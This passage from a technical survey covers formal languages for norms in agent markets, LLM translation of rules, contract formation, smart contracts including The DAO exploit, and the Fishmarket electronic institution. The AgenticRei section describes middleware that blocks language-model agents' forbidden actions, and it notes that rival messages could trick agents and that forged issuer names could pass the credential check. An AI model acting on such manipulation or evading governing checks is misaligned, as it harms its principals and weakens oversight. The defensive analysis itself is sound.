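The language can express both regimentation, which blocks violations, and enforcement, which punishes them. A designer can switch from the first to the second by replacing one rule. In a Dutch auction, for example, the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody bids. One of García-Camino's rules blocks bids from any buyer whose credit is below the current price. An alternative rule lets such a buyer bid. If the buyer wins and cannot pay, the rule deducts 10% of the price from the buyer's credit and obliges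 the auctioneer to reopen the bidding at more than 120% of the old price.

The drawback of this freedom is that the language gives "forbidden" no fixed meaning. If the designer leaves not(prh(E)) out of the central rule, the platform will accept forbidden messages whenever some permission covers them. Such omissions are easy to make. One of the rules García-Camino prints fines an agent 10% of its credit for a forbidden message but does not delete the attempt. Unless another rule deletes the attempt, the agent loses a further 10% at every step.

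### Event calculus and answer-set programming

The event calculus is a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events. Anything that can change over time, such as a debt, is a fluent, and rules specify which events start and stop it. For the seller's duty:

initiatedAt(owes(seller, access) = true, T) ← happensAt(sign(deal), T)

terminatedAt(owes(seller, access) = true, T) ← happensAt(give_access(seller), T)

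A fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. This principle is called inertia, and it means nobody has to write a rule to keep a duty in force from 9:00 to 9:01. Unlike in the NPL(s) code, the duty here stays in force after the noon deadline, because no rule ends it then.

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) uses a version called the Run-Time Event Calculus. It reads a live stream of messages, some of which may arrive late, and computes the intervals when each fluent holds. If the agents sign at 9:00 and the buyer gets access at 12:10, the duty holds from 9:00 to 12:10. Subtracting the time before the noon deadline leaves ten minutes of lateness. The contract could then charge $5 a minute instead of a flat $50.

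In answer-set programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds the solutions. InstAL is a language for institutions that compiles to such programs. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a sale as an example:

```
sale(Seller,Buyer) generates intSale(Seller,Buyer)
  if hasGood(Seller), hasMoney(Buyer);
```

The keyword "generates" expresses a constitutive rule. In this example, a sale message counts as a sale within the institution if the seller has the good and the buyer has the money. "Initiates" and "terminates" start and stop fluents, as in the event calculus. An obligation lists an act, the event or condition before which it must happen, and a violation event that occurs if the act has not happened by then.

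A market designer can use the solver to search possible histories before any agent trades. The designer could ask for a history in which the seller collects $500 and the buyer gets fewer than 100 hours, and the solver would find the one in which the machine drops out at 12:05. It would miss this history if the model didn't include machines dropping out, as it would miss any trick that depends on an event the designer left out.

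Such a search would also show that, in De Vos's example, a seller with nothing to sell could end up in a contract that requires nothing of anyone. One line starts a contract after any sale message, but the duties to transfer and pay depend on the seller having the good and the buyer having the money. This may be a simplification for teaching, but it would be a bug in a real market.

Production rules, answer-set programming and the event calculus suit different jobs. García-Camino notes that his production rules can compute the next state but can't plan ahead or reconstruct missing facts. A market could reasonably use answer-set programming to test its rules before launch and the event calculus to monitor live trade.

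### AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply executable norms to language-model agents. Their prototype, AgenticRei, dates from June 2026 and uses an older policy language called Rei. It sits in the middleware, between the agent and the tools or other agents it wants to reach, and handles each attempted action in three steps:

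1. **Extract.** It takes the actor, the action and the resource from the agent's structured request. It also discards credentials from issuers that the policy does not list as trusted.
2. **Evaluate.** A separate logic engine checks these items against the rules and returns "permit" or "prohibit". If no rule applies or something breaks, the answer is a denial.
3. **Apply.** The middleware either lets the action proceed and adds any resulting duties to the reply, or blocks it and returns an explanation.

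The language model plays no part in deciding whether an action is allowed. A rival's message might still trick an agent into attempting a forbidden action, but the middleware would block it.

Duties are attached to permissions. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. An obligation manager registers the duty with a deadline before the agent sees the result, and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. Rei also has dispensations, which waive a duty in stated circumstances. In the computing market, permission to use the hours could carry a duty to pay within an hour.

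In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The logic query took under one millisecond, and most of the rest was communication between programs on the same machine. A remote engine would add network delay, but this would hardly matter for an agent that takes seconds to write each message.

The prototype simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so an agent could pass by forging the right name. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the system to production agent software. The system guarantees that a duty is issued, but fulfilling it is up to the agent. They propose signed digital receipts as evidence of fulfilment, though what evidence should count is still an open question.

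### Do ordinary policy engines lack obligations?

Many companies already control software with policy engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is Rego. Joshi and colleagues argue that these engines can allow or deny an action but have no native way to express what the agent must do afterwards. They concede that a policy's author can work around this by writing a separate rule that checks, for example, whether a log entry exists, and linking the rules by hand.

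The workaround works well when the duty can come before the action. For example, a rule can block an agent from installing software until the notice has gone out. This is arguably better than AgenticRei's approach, since the agent can't install the software and then forget the notice. The workaround works poorly when the duty must come afterwards, because a rule that runs only when an agent requests something will never catch a buyer that takes delivery and makes no further requests.

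Catching that buyer requires a list of open duties and a clock. But AgenticRei also relies on a separate component, the obligation manager, to track deadlines. A programmer could add a similar component to Open Policy Agent, because a Rego policy can return structured data, such as a list of duties, along with its verdict.

Some access-control standards come closer to supporting obligations natively. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, XACML, has obligations as instructions to the enforcing software, though it does not track them over time. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the US standards agency NIST, has obligations of the form "when this event occurs, the system does that". In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested one such obligation in each of four policies on NIST's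 reference software, which carried out all four responses. The platform performs NGAC's obligations automatically, so they suit releasing $500 from escrow but not delivering computing hours, which only the seller can do.

Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call such requirements "structurally inexpressible" in allow/deny engines. These engines do lack a standard way to track a duty from start to finish. Each developer has to build one, so two platforms may treat the same duty as ending at different times.

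### When two norms conflict

Two norms conflict when an agent cannot comply with both, or when one permits what the other forbids. For example, the seller must give the buyer access by noon, but a security rule forbids giving access to anyone under investigation. If the platform starts investigating the buyer at 11:30, before the seller has given access, the seller cannot comply with both. Numerical limits can also conflict, as in García-Camino's example of an agent that is obliged to pay more than €50 but forbidden to pay more than €20.

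In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, which is safe but inflexible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that forbids exporting regulated data but wants to let an agent export it with a credential from the compliance office. In Rei, a policy writer can add a rule that gives this permission priority over the ban. That rule is itself part of the policy, so a higher authority can control who changes it.

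Defeasible deontic logic also resolves conflicts between rules by priority, using a "superiority relation". A conclusion follows only if every applicable rule against it has lower priority than some applicable rule for it. If neither of two conflicting rules has priority, neither conclusion follows, but a running platform still has to respond. When an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, García-Camino's language lets the designer choose whether to ignore the attempted action, let the obligation override the prohibition, or raise an exception for the institution to handle.

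In the computing deal, the security rule should presumably take priority, but the seller should not owe $50 for obeying it. Defeasible logic would excuse the seller, as it does after a power failure. The NPL(s) code above would still mark the duty as violated at noon, because nothing in it makes the duty expire when an investigation begins. The designer has to make the priority change the state of the overridden norm as well as block access.

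Software can detect some conflicts between rules before any agent acts. Habib and colleagues' compiler reports an error if one rule permits and another forbids the same action under the same condition, and a warning if the conditions differ. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks this kind of check. García-Camino warns that checking in advance becomes slow when rules contain many numerical constraints, and proposes resolving those conflicts as they arise.

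### Translating English into norms

Most rules and contracts are written in English first, and formalising them by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced coder manages about four or five pages a day. Specialists also make mistakes. One of AgenticRei's sample policies is meant to stop a payments agent from making high-value payments without approval. As printed, it permits only approved payments and denies everything else by default, so it would also block small payments unless another policy permitted them.

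An intermediate step is to split each sentence into standard parts. Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar of institutions" for this in 1995, with five fields, and Saba Siddiki and colleagues added the object field in 2011. The delivery clause fits it as follows:

| Field | Delivery clause |
|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | the seller agent |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | must |
| Aim (the action) | provide |
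| Object (what the action affects) | access to 100 hours on the named chip |
| Conditions (when, where and how) | by noon, once the agents have signed |
| Or else (the sanction) | or pay $50 |

In the original version of the grammar, the object was part of the aim, so providing computing hours and providing an invoice were two different aims. A separate object field lets software find every clause about the same goods. Crawford and Ostrom call a statement a rule only if it has an "or else". A statement without one is a norm, and a statement that also lacks a deontic is a shared strategy, such as a habit of quoting prices by the hour. *IG Parser* (2025) describes software for encoding text in a later version of the grammar by Christopher Frantz and Siddiki, which also covers constitutive statements such as "working access counts as delivery".

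Language models can now do much of this translation. Horner and colleagues had several models turn part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. A fine-tuned GPT-4o gave one of the best results, fully reproducing 36 of the experts' 52 rules. Of the 45 rules it wrote, 9 did not fully match any of the experts' rules. All the models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly.

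These scores probably overstate the errors, since some unmatched rules were reasonable readings that the experts left out. Human coders also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Even after they agreed on common terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules corresponded in meaning.

A small model can get even the basic type of a rule wrong. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters misclassified 13% of 443 rules from institutional policies. It labeled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of "may". A much simpler statistical classifier misclassified just under 10% of the rules. Stronger models should do better still, but mistaking a permission for an obligation in a contract could turn a seller's option to substitute an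 equivalent chip into a duty to do so.

Habib and colleagues measured whether each translation was faithful to its source sentence, rather than whether it matched one expert's wording. In their system, a 27-billion-parameter model fills in a template similar to Crawford and Ostrom's, and ordinary code compiles the result. The system translated 95.7% of 714 sentences from software requirements faithfully, although only 44.5% exactly matched the expert version. In 18 of the 31 errors, it reduced a permission or duty to a statement that one thing belongs to another. In seven it gave an obligation the wrong trigger, and in four it dropped a condition. The researchers graded the output themselves, without seeing which system had produced it.

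An error rate of 4.3% per sentence is still high for a contract. If errors were independent, a contract with 20 such sentences would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one. Habib and colleagues reduce the risk with back-translation, in which software turns each formal rule back into English and a model compares it with the source sentence. This check and a few simple tests sent 10.5% of the sentences to human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewers corrected all 26, the chance of an error in the 20-sentence contract would fall to about 13%.

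*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the model that translates a rule back into English is not given the original text, so it can't read the intended meaning into a faulty rule. The paper also requires a separate check that every relevant requirement has a rule, because translating existing rules back into English can't reveal a missing one.

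A platform can still misapply a correctly translated policy. NIST's software cannot check conditions, so directly exporting the policies from Habib and colleagues made 98 of 715 permissions broader than the text allowed. They recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the export, which blocks those actions unless another program checks the condition.

Kouvaras and colleagues also report high accuracy when language models write rules for the Run-Time Event Calculus. For two parts of an argumentation protocol, the output was identical to the hand-written rules. But their prompts describe each condition in careful, numbered English, so a person has already done much of the formalising. Agents that negotiate in ordinary English will rarely be so precise. Before signing, they could translate their deal into formal rules, jointly check a translation of those rules back into English, and agree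 that the formal version prevails if it differs from the English one.

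## How a message becomes a binding contract

Two agents may agree on the wording of the computing deal and still owe each other nothing. The deal binds them once one sends a message accepting the other's offer, and the rules of the institution that receives the message determine whether it counts as an acceptance. If the buyer agent sends the message at 9:00, it creates a debt, but the same bytes have no effect if a stranger sends them or if the buyer agent sends them after the offer has lapsed.

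### What counts as an acceptance

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, such as driving, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. The rules of chess, for example, make a certain move count as check. His *Human Social Reality and Language* shows how constitutive rules stack, with each rule applying to what the previous one created. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. In the computing deal, the bytes count as a message from the buyer agent, the message counts as an acceptance, and the acceptance creates a contract. A lender could add another layer by counting the contract as collateral.

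Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argued that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. On their account, owning land amounts to two instructions, which are to use the land if you occupied it first and to keep off it if somebody else did. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replied that these instructions don't give anyone a right, and that an owner isn't required to use the land.

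A programmer who agrees with Hindriks and Guala could delete the word "contract" from the rulebook and write instead that the seller must deliver once a certain message arrives. This works for duties, but it is clumsy for abilities, such as a holder's ability to transfer computing hours, because an ability is not an instruction to anybody. It also requires more rules. If a market recognises five ways of accepting an offer and attaches eight consequences to a contract, linking each way directly to each consequence takes 40 rules, compared with 13 if "contract" is kept as an intermediate step.

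Agents that bargain in ordinary English make the first step harder. "Sounds good, let's do it" may be an acceptance or a polite way to keep talking, and "yes, if you add five hours" is a counteroffer. A market could let agents negotiate however they like but count only one fixed form of message as an acceptance. An agent could still send that message by mistake, but nobody would have to guess whether a message was an acceptance.

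### Power without permission

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used the counts-as relation to analyse institutional power, the capacity to create an institutional fact by performing an act. In an example they borrowed from David Makinson, a church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless the two promise to bring up their children in the faith. If a priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the couple are still married, though the church may punish the priest. The priest has the power to marry them but not the permission. Jones and Sergot added that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony keeps the power but lacks the practical ability to use it.

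Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, built these distinctions into a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying digital information online. Simplified, their central rule in the event calculus is:

initiatedAt(contract(merchant, consumer) = true, T) ← happensAt(accept(consumer, quote), T), holdsAt(power(consumer, accept(quote)) = true, T)

A contract starts when the consumer accepts the merchant's quote, if the consumer has the power to accept at that time. It has this power if both agents still hold their roles, the merchant issued the quote validly and the quote has not expired. To have permission to accept, the consumer must also be able to afford the price. A consumer without the money can therefore still make a binding contract by accepting, but the institution may penalise it for doing so.

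An agent can also have permission to send a message without the power to give it institutional effect. Suppose a merchant may send a consumer up to ten unsolicited quotes, but has the power to issue a quote only when the consumer has asked for one. An unsolicited quote is then permitted but has no institutional effect, so it works as an advertisement and the consumer cannot accept it. If the designer drops the requirement that the consumer ask first, the eleventh unsolicited quote is forbidden but valid. The consumer can hold the merchant to it while the platform fines the merchant for spam.

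In an agent market, the most common conflict will probably be between an agent and its own principal. Suppose the buyer's principal has told its agent never to spend more than $400, and the agent accepts the seller's offer at $500. Artikis and Sergot treat such instructions as internal to the agent and keep them out of the protocol. On the platform, then, the sale is valid, and the principal can complain only about its own agent. (Whether a court would agree is a separate question.)

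The platform could instead let principals register spending limits, so that an acceptance above $400 is void. This protects the principal but can hurt the seller, who may have turned away another customer before learning that it has no deal. Publishing the limits would warn sellers but also reveal how much they can charge. A private check at the moment of acceptance seems the best compromise. If the check fails, the seller learns only that the limit is below its price.

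The OCeAN model, developed in Lugano and Milan, also separates power from permission. In *Artificial Institutions*, Fornara, Viganò and colleagues (2008) call the power an "authorization". For example, only the president of a meeting can open it by declaring it open. Fornara and colleagues' comparison of institutional models explains that in OCeAN an act without power is void, while an act without permission takes effect but puts the agent in violation. ANTE, the contracting framework, has no explicit permissions or prohibitions, and an act that is not allowed has no effect. It therefore cannot represent a sale that is valid but wrongful. Voiding the act is safer when its effects would be hard to undo. OCeAN's treatment is fairer to an innocent counterparty, because the sale stands and the penalty falls on the agent that broke the rule.

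### From offer to payment

The table follows the computing deal when everything goes well, using NetBill's conditions for offers and ANTE's for events outside the platform.

| Event | What it counts as | Condition | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:55: the seller agent sends its terms | an offer, open for ten minutes | the sender holds the role of seller | the buyer agent gains the power to accept |
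| 9:00: the buyer agent sends its acceptance | an acceptance, which creates the contract | the offer is open and both agents still hold their roles | the seller owes access by noon |
| 11:58: a checking service reports that a test job ran | delivery | the platform has certified the service | the seller has fulfilled its duty and the buyer owes $500 |
| 12:01: the escrow service reports a transfer of $500 | payment | the platform has certified the service | the buyer has fulfilled its duty |

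The offer creates no duty to deliver, but a buyer can create one by accepting it. If a seller agent with capacity for one order sends the same offer to 20 buyers, it may end up with 20 contracts. Under NetBill's rules, a consumer can no longer accept a quote once the merchant gives up its role, even if the quote has not expired. A seller that regrets an offer could therefore escape it by resigning, and a market should probably prevent this.

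The first two events are messages between the parties, which the platform can detect itself. The other two happen outside the platform, so it depends on somebody to report them.

### Reports that ANTE accepts

Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, set out the contract model behind ANTE. Agents deal with each other wherever they like, and the institution learns about their dealings only from statements addressed to it. Constitutive rules decide which statements create facts. Slightly simplified, the rule for payment is:

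says(b, transferred(buyer, seller, $500)) ∧ role(b, bank) → payment(buyer, seller, $500)

In ANTE, certified third parties establish the facts of a transaction: a bank for money, a delivery tracker for goods and a messenger for documents. A buyer's claim to have paid does not establish payment as a fact. Several agents can hold the same role, so the market need not depend on a single bank.

A payment can also become a fact without a third party, if the buyer states that it has paid and the seller states that it has collected the money. This takes little effort and is fairly safe, because the seller gives up a claim by confirming. It does not help when the parties disagree. An early version of the delivery rule took the time of delivery from the buyer's statement. If the seller reported access at 11:58 and the buyer reported it at 12:10, the institution would record 12:10, so a dishonest buyer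 could easily earn $50 by reporting a later time.

ANTE makes agents responsible for getting their own performance recognised, and treats an agent that fails to do so as in violation. This is reasonable when certified reporters are reliable and quick, but if the checking service crashes at 11:57, an honest seller cannot prove that it performed. The basic version of the model also assumes that the institution records each fact as it occurs. Otherwise, the institution might have to withdraw a violation when a late report arrived.

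### Deadlines that the other party can extend

Most formal models treat an obligation as violated as soon as its deadline passes. Lopes Cardoso argues that this is too rigid for business, where both parties usually want the deal to succeed, and draws an alternative from the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods. Under the convention, a buyer may give a late seller extra time, and the seller may in some cases still remedy the failure at its own expense. The buyer may end the contract if the failure amounts to a "fundamental breach", and may refuse goods that arrive before the agreed date.

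ANTE's obligations therefore name two parties and a window of time:

O<sub>seller,buyer</sub>(11:00 ≺ access ≺ 12:00)

The seller must give the buyer access between 11:00 and noon. Lopes Cardoso calls the start of this window a "liveline". The liveline matters if the buyer's 100 hours of computing time start running on access, because access at 9:30 would then waste some of those hours before the buyer's data was ready. If the seller gives access before 11:00, the buyer may object.

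If the seller hasn't provided access by noon, this is a deadline violation, but the obligation is not yet violated. The buyer can wait and let the seller fulfil the obligation late, say at 12:10, or it can "denounce" the failure, after which the seller can no longer fulfil the obligation and has violated it. Once access arrives, the buyer can no longer denounce. A contract can still attach the $50 to the deadline violation, so that a buyer who waits is also compensated.

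This fits commercial practice better than automatic breach, but it lets the buyer keep the contract if the price rises and leave if it falls. If the market price of the hours falls to $300 at 12:02, a buyer that would otherwise have waited can denounce the seller and buy elsewhere for $200 less. The UN convention limits this by requiring the breach to be fundamental, which is one of the vague standards that are hard to express in logic. A drafter could instead set a fixed grace period, say 15 minutes, in which the buyer may claim the $50 but may not denounce the seller.

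### Contracts inside contracts

Businesses often sign a general agreement and then place many orders under it. ANTE represents each agreement as a context, and contexts can nest. An order inherits rules from its agreement, and the agreement inherits rules from the institution. The inherited rules act as defaults, so agents write only the rules that differ.

Lopes Cardoso's example is a supply agreement between three agents, Jim, Sam and Tom. Under the institution's default rule, an order obliges the supplier to deliver and the customer to pay within two days. The agreement gives Jim five days to deliver orders of more than 99 units and lets Sam, who has a stronger position, pay only after delivery. If Tom orders five units from Jim, the default applies, but if he orders 100, Jim's special rule overrides it.

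One rule defeats another if the same facts trigger both and its context is nested inside the other's. This test is simple to compute but easy to get wrong. For example, Sam's advantage requires two rules. One covers Sam's orders and creates only the supplier's duty to deliver, and the other makes Sam pay within two days of delivery. The first is necessary even though the default already requires delivery within two days. An order triggers the default, while a delivery triggers Sam's payment rule, so without the first rule nothing would defeat the default, and Sam would have to pay within two days of ordering.

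A more serious limit is that agents can override every rule in this model. Lopes Cardoso intends this, because the defaults are meant to help agents make contracts, not to restrain them. But a market also needs some rules that the parties cannot waive, such as a ban on sham trades, because the parties to a sham trade would otherwise agree to waive it.

### What smart contracts settle by themselves

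ANTE records that the buyer owes $500, but somebody else has to move the money. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, both records the debt and moves the money. It can hold assets and transfers them when the conditions in its code are met. Many computers run the program on the same data and must agree on the result, so no single company can quietly change it.

For the computing deal, the code could do the following:

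```
start when buyer has deposited $500 and seller has deposited $50
if checker reports access before noon:
    send $550 to seller
if noon has passed without a report:
    send $50 to buyer
```

The seller's deposit is necessary because the program can enforce a payment only from assets it holds. Without involving a court, the program prevents either party from spending the deposits elsewhere, refusing to pay after a report of delivery or arguing about how much is due. If both assets in a trade are on the same blockchain, as when one token is swapped for another, the program can also make the exchange all or nothing, so neither party has to hand over its asset first.

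Computing time is not on a blockchain, so the program cannot observe whether the buyer can log in. It needs a report from an outside service, called an oracle. An oracle does the same job as ANTE's certified third parties, but a wrong report does more harm because the code pays at once and has no built-in way to get the money back. A contract can query several oracles and use the majority answer, or require each oracle to put up a deposit that it loses for a false report. These precautions cost money, and for a purchase of a few cents it is cheaper to accept an occasional loss.

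NetBill, a system for selling digital goods, uses an intermediary that holds both the consumer's payment and the merchant's goods. The intermediary can cancel the exchange if the payment doesn't clear or the goods are not of the agreed quality. A market could handle a data file this way, but not next week's computing hours, which can't be held in escrow.

### A missing case and a faulty line

The code above pays the buyer $50 after noon but doesn't specify what happens to the buyer's $500. If the seller never delivers, the $500 stays in the program permanently, and if the seller delivers at 12:10, it has no way to get paid. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. When a paper contract omits a case, a judge or a default rule can fill the gap. A program does only what its code implies, so this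 one does nothing with the $500.

On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, a program runs only when somebody sends it a transaction. The code therefore cannot pay the buyer at noon unless an agent sends a transaction at that time.

Errors in a contract can be worse than gaps. In spring 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Its terms gave the code priority over any description in English. When an investor left the fund and withdrew a share of the money, the program, in simplified form, looked up the investor's balance, sent that amount and only then reduced the balance to zero. But the investor could be another program, and Ethereum runs a receiving program as the payment arrives. A receiver with a balance of 100 ether could request another withdrawal before the fund had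 updated its records. The recorded balance would still be 100, so the fund would send another 100, and the receiver could keep repeating the request.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker used this error to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into an account the attacker controlled. Another part of the code locked the money there for 27 days, which gave others time to debate a response. Some argued that the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. On 20 July most of the network adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

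The argument was hard to settle partly because the code dealt only with power. It determined which withdrawals would take effect but had no separate way to mark any as forbidden. Under a rule like those Artikis and Sergot use, the withdrawals could have been both effective and wrongful, which is how most people saw them. The outcome also supports Searle's view that money and property last only as long as people collectively accept them. The attacker's title to the ether depended on a version of the ledger that most users stopped accepting.

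### Rigid execution or room to renegotiate

Renegotiation is valuable because agents learn things after they sign. Suppose a second buyer offers the seller $40 extra to be served first, and waiting until 2:00 would cost the first buyer only $20. Under the code the seller refuses, because delay would cost it the $50. If the agents could amend the deal, the seller could pay the first buyer $30 to wait, and each would be $10 better off. Excuses are also valuable, because a seller that must pay whenever the power fails will charge every customer for that risk, and a small seller may be unable to bear it.

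But the possibility of renegotiation also invites abuse. At 11:55, with the buyer's training job ready to start, the seller could demand another $100 for access. This threat is less attractive if the seller is certain to lose a deposit, but the loss is certain only if nobody can be persuaded to waive it. Language-model agents are a particular worry because a rival may be able to persuade one to extend a deadline. To excuse a seller for a power failure, the platform also needs a reliable report that the failure happened, and the seller is usually the one who knows.

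Rigid execution therefore suits small, standard purchases. Most x402 payments are for a few cents, which is too little to be worth disputing. Flexibility is more useful in larger deals, and a smart contract can provide some. The code can let the two agents change the terms if both sign, or a principal that fears its agent could be manipulated can keep that power for itself. The code can also hold the money for an hour after a disputed report and let a named arbitrator decide who gets it. The parties then have to trust the arbitrator, which many users of smart contracts hoped to avoid. The DAO's investors had named no arbitrator, and they got their money back only because most of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite its ledger. A network is unlikely to do that for a buyer who is owed $50.

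## Electronic institutions and the blocking of invalid actions

A message with no institutional effect can still do harm if it reaches other agents. A stranger's "acceptance" does not bind the seller agent in the computing deal, but a badly built seller agent might reserve machines for the stranger anyway. The classic electronic institutions prevented this by regimentation, which meant that each agent could communicate only through the platform's own software, which passed on valid messages and blocked all others. The original design comes from a Catalan fish auction. AgenticRei's middleware does a similar job for language-model agents and their tools.

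### The Fishmarket

In the port of Blanes, fishermen sell their catch through an auction house, the *llotja*, which labels each box of fish, offers the boxes in the order the boats came in, collects the money and pays the fishermen. Each sale is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until a buyer says "mine". In *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega (1997) turned this procedure into Fishmarket, an auction house for software agents, and argued that the same design would suit other kinds of structured trading.

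The design starts with a shared vocabulary and a set of roles. As Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, defines it, everything an agent does inside the institution is a message of the form

λ(speaker, hearer; φ; t)

where λ is the type of speech act, such as a request or a declaration, φ is the content and t is the time. The institution fixes the available types, the terms that φ may contain and the roles. Staff agents, which the institution controls, play internal roles such as auctioneer. Outside agents play external roles such as buyer and seller. "Mine" is a valid message from a buyer but not from a seller, however much money the seller has.

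Agents talk within scenes, each of which covers one activity, such as admitting buyers or bidding for a box. A scene's protocol is a state machine, a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation and whose arcs are labelled with the messages or time-outs that move it from one state to another. The scene also specifies the states in which each role may enter or leave, and how many agents may play each role. If the computing deal were a scene, the buyer agent's acceptance would move it from "offered" to "agreed". Because "agreed" has no outgoing arc for an acceptance, a second copy of the message could not create a second contract.

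Transitions join the scenes into a network. A buyer in the Fishmarket goes from admission to the auction room, then to settlement, and then to the exit. Some transitions let an agent choose its next scene, and others make several agents wait for one another. An agent may also change roles as it moves between scenes. A rule that buyers must pay before leaving becomes a condition on the arc to the exit.

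Each agent has a governor, a program controlled by the institution that makes all this binding. According to Fornara and colleagues, the governor holds the institution's rules and an up-to-date copy of its state. When the agent sends a message, the governor compares it with the arcs that leave the current state. If one matches, the message takes effect and the state changes; otherwise, no other agent receives the message. The governor also notifies its agent of events that the agent's role entitles it to know about, and tracks the agent's commitments. Separate manager programs for the scenes, the transitions and the whole institution keep the state consistent.

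A governor never examines how its agent reaches decisions, so people can take part through a suitable interface, and a developer can replace one model with another without telling anybody.

### One round of bidding

*Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) gives the algorithm for a round, with adjustable prices, delays and fines. Suppose the price of a box starts at €30 and falls by €1 at a time, down to the seller's reserve price of €12. Buyer agents A and B have €100 of credit each, and C has €10. After a failed bid, the price restarts 25% higher, and the fine for a bid that the buyer can't cover is 25% of the price.

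1. The auctioneer calls €30, €29 and so on. At €26 a seller agent sends a bid. No arc lets a seller bid, so its governor blocks the message, and neither the auctioneer nor the buyers learn of it.
2. At €24 A and B both bid. This is a collision, so nobody gets the box, and the auctioneer restarts at €30.
3. A and B now hold back, and C bids alone at €20. C is a buyer and the price is open, so its governor passes the bid on. The credit check finds only €10, so there is no sale. C pays a €5 fine, and the auctioneer restarts at €25.
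4. A bids alone at €22. Its credit covers the price, so A gets the box and its credit falls to €78.

If C had been unable to pay the fine, the institution would have expelled it and restarted the round without it.

The seller agent's bid affected nobody, but C's bid, a valid message that broke a rule, delayed everyone else. The llotja in Blanes prevents such bids by checking each buyer's credit beforehand.

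Software agents also needed a tie-breaking rule, because two agents with the same strategy may bid at the same moment every time. The algorithm therefore counts successive collisions and, after a set number, picks one of the bidders at random. But as printed, it resets the count whenever a price passes without a bid, so two agents that always bid at €24 would collide, let the prices from €30 to €25 go by, and collide again, forever. Their governors would forward every bid, since each is valid.

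### From a diagram to a running market

The Barcelona researchers later built tools so that nobody had to program each institution from scratch. In ISLANDER, a graphical editor, a designer draws the scenes and transitions and defines the vocabulary. Before the market opens, the editor checks four things, which Fornara and colleagues list:

- The specification defines every role and every term that the messages use.
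- Every role in a scene has a way in and a way out, with a path between them.
- Agents can reach every state of a scene from its initial state.
- Agents that take on a commitment can reach the scene where they have to fulfil it.

The last check would catch a market in which winning bidders had no route to the settlement room. None of the four checks would catch the endless collisions, because the diagram contains a way out of the loop, but the two agents never take it. A companion tool, SIMDEI, simulates the institution before launch and could reveal the problem if the tester thought to include two agents with the same strategy.

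AMELI runs the finished institution. It reads the file that ISLANDER produces, starts the governors and managers, and applies the rules in the file to every message. To run a different kind of market, the operator loads a different file. Outside agents can connect only to their governors, not to the managers. Another tool generates skeleton agents that can already navigate the scenes, so a developer only has to write the code that makes their decisions.

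Because AMELI is this strict, it blocks every action the designer did not specify, including actions that both parties would want. If the seller's chip breaks down at 11:00 and the seller agent offers a faster one at the same price, a scene without an arc for substitutions will block the offer. Noriega considers strict blocking right for electronic commerce, where stable rules and clear liability matter most, but doubts that it suits medical protocols, because doctors have to handle unforeseen cases. Agents that negotiate in ordinary English probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A market designer could leave their bargaining unrestricted and regiment only the few messages that create or discharge a debt.

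AMELI can run on several machines, but one operator still controls all the governors. Fornara and colleagues describe a proposed peer-to-peer variant meant to handle more agents. It would also suit loosely connected institutions that share an environment. This variant looks attractive for an agent economy without a central operator, but someone would still have to run the governors. If a seller ran its governor on its own machine, it could alter the program, so other agents would need a way to verify what the governor had let through.

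### Which systems went into use

The published record of real use is thin.

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fishmarket | auctions between software agents | working research system, used for student tournaments |
| MASFIT | remote bidding by agents in real fish auctions | pilot with two auction houses; commercial launch still pending in 2006 |
| Compranet | Mexican government procurement | deployed, in full operation by about 2002 |
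| ANTE | contracts between agents | prototype |
| MANET, an extension of OCeAN | energy trading | prototype market; complete version under development |
| Peer-to-peer variant of AMELI | institutions without a central infrastructure | prototype under construction |

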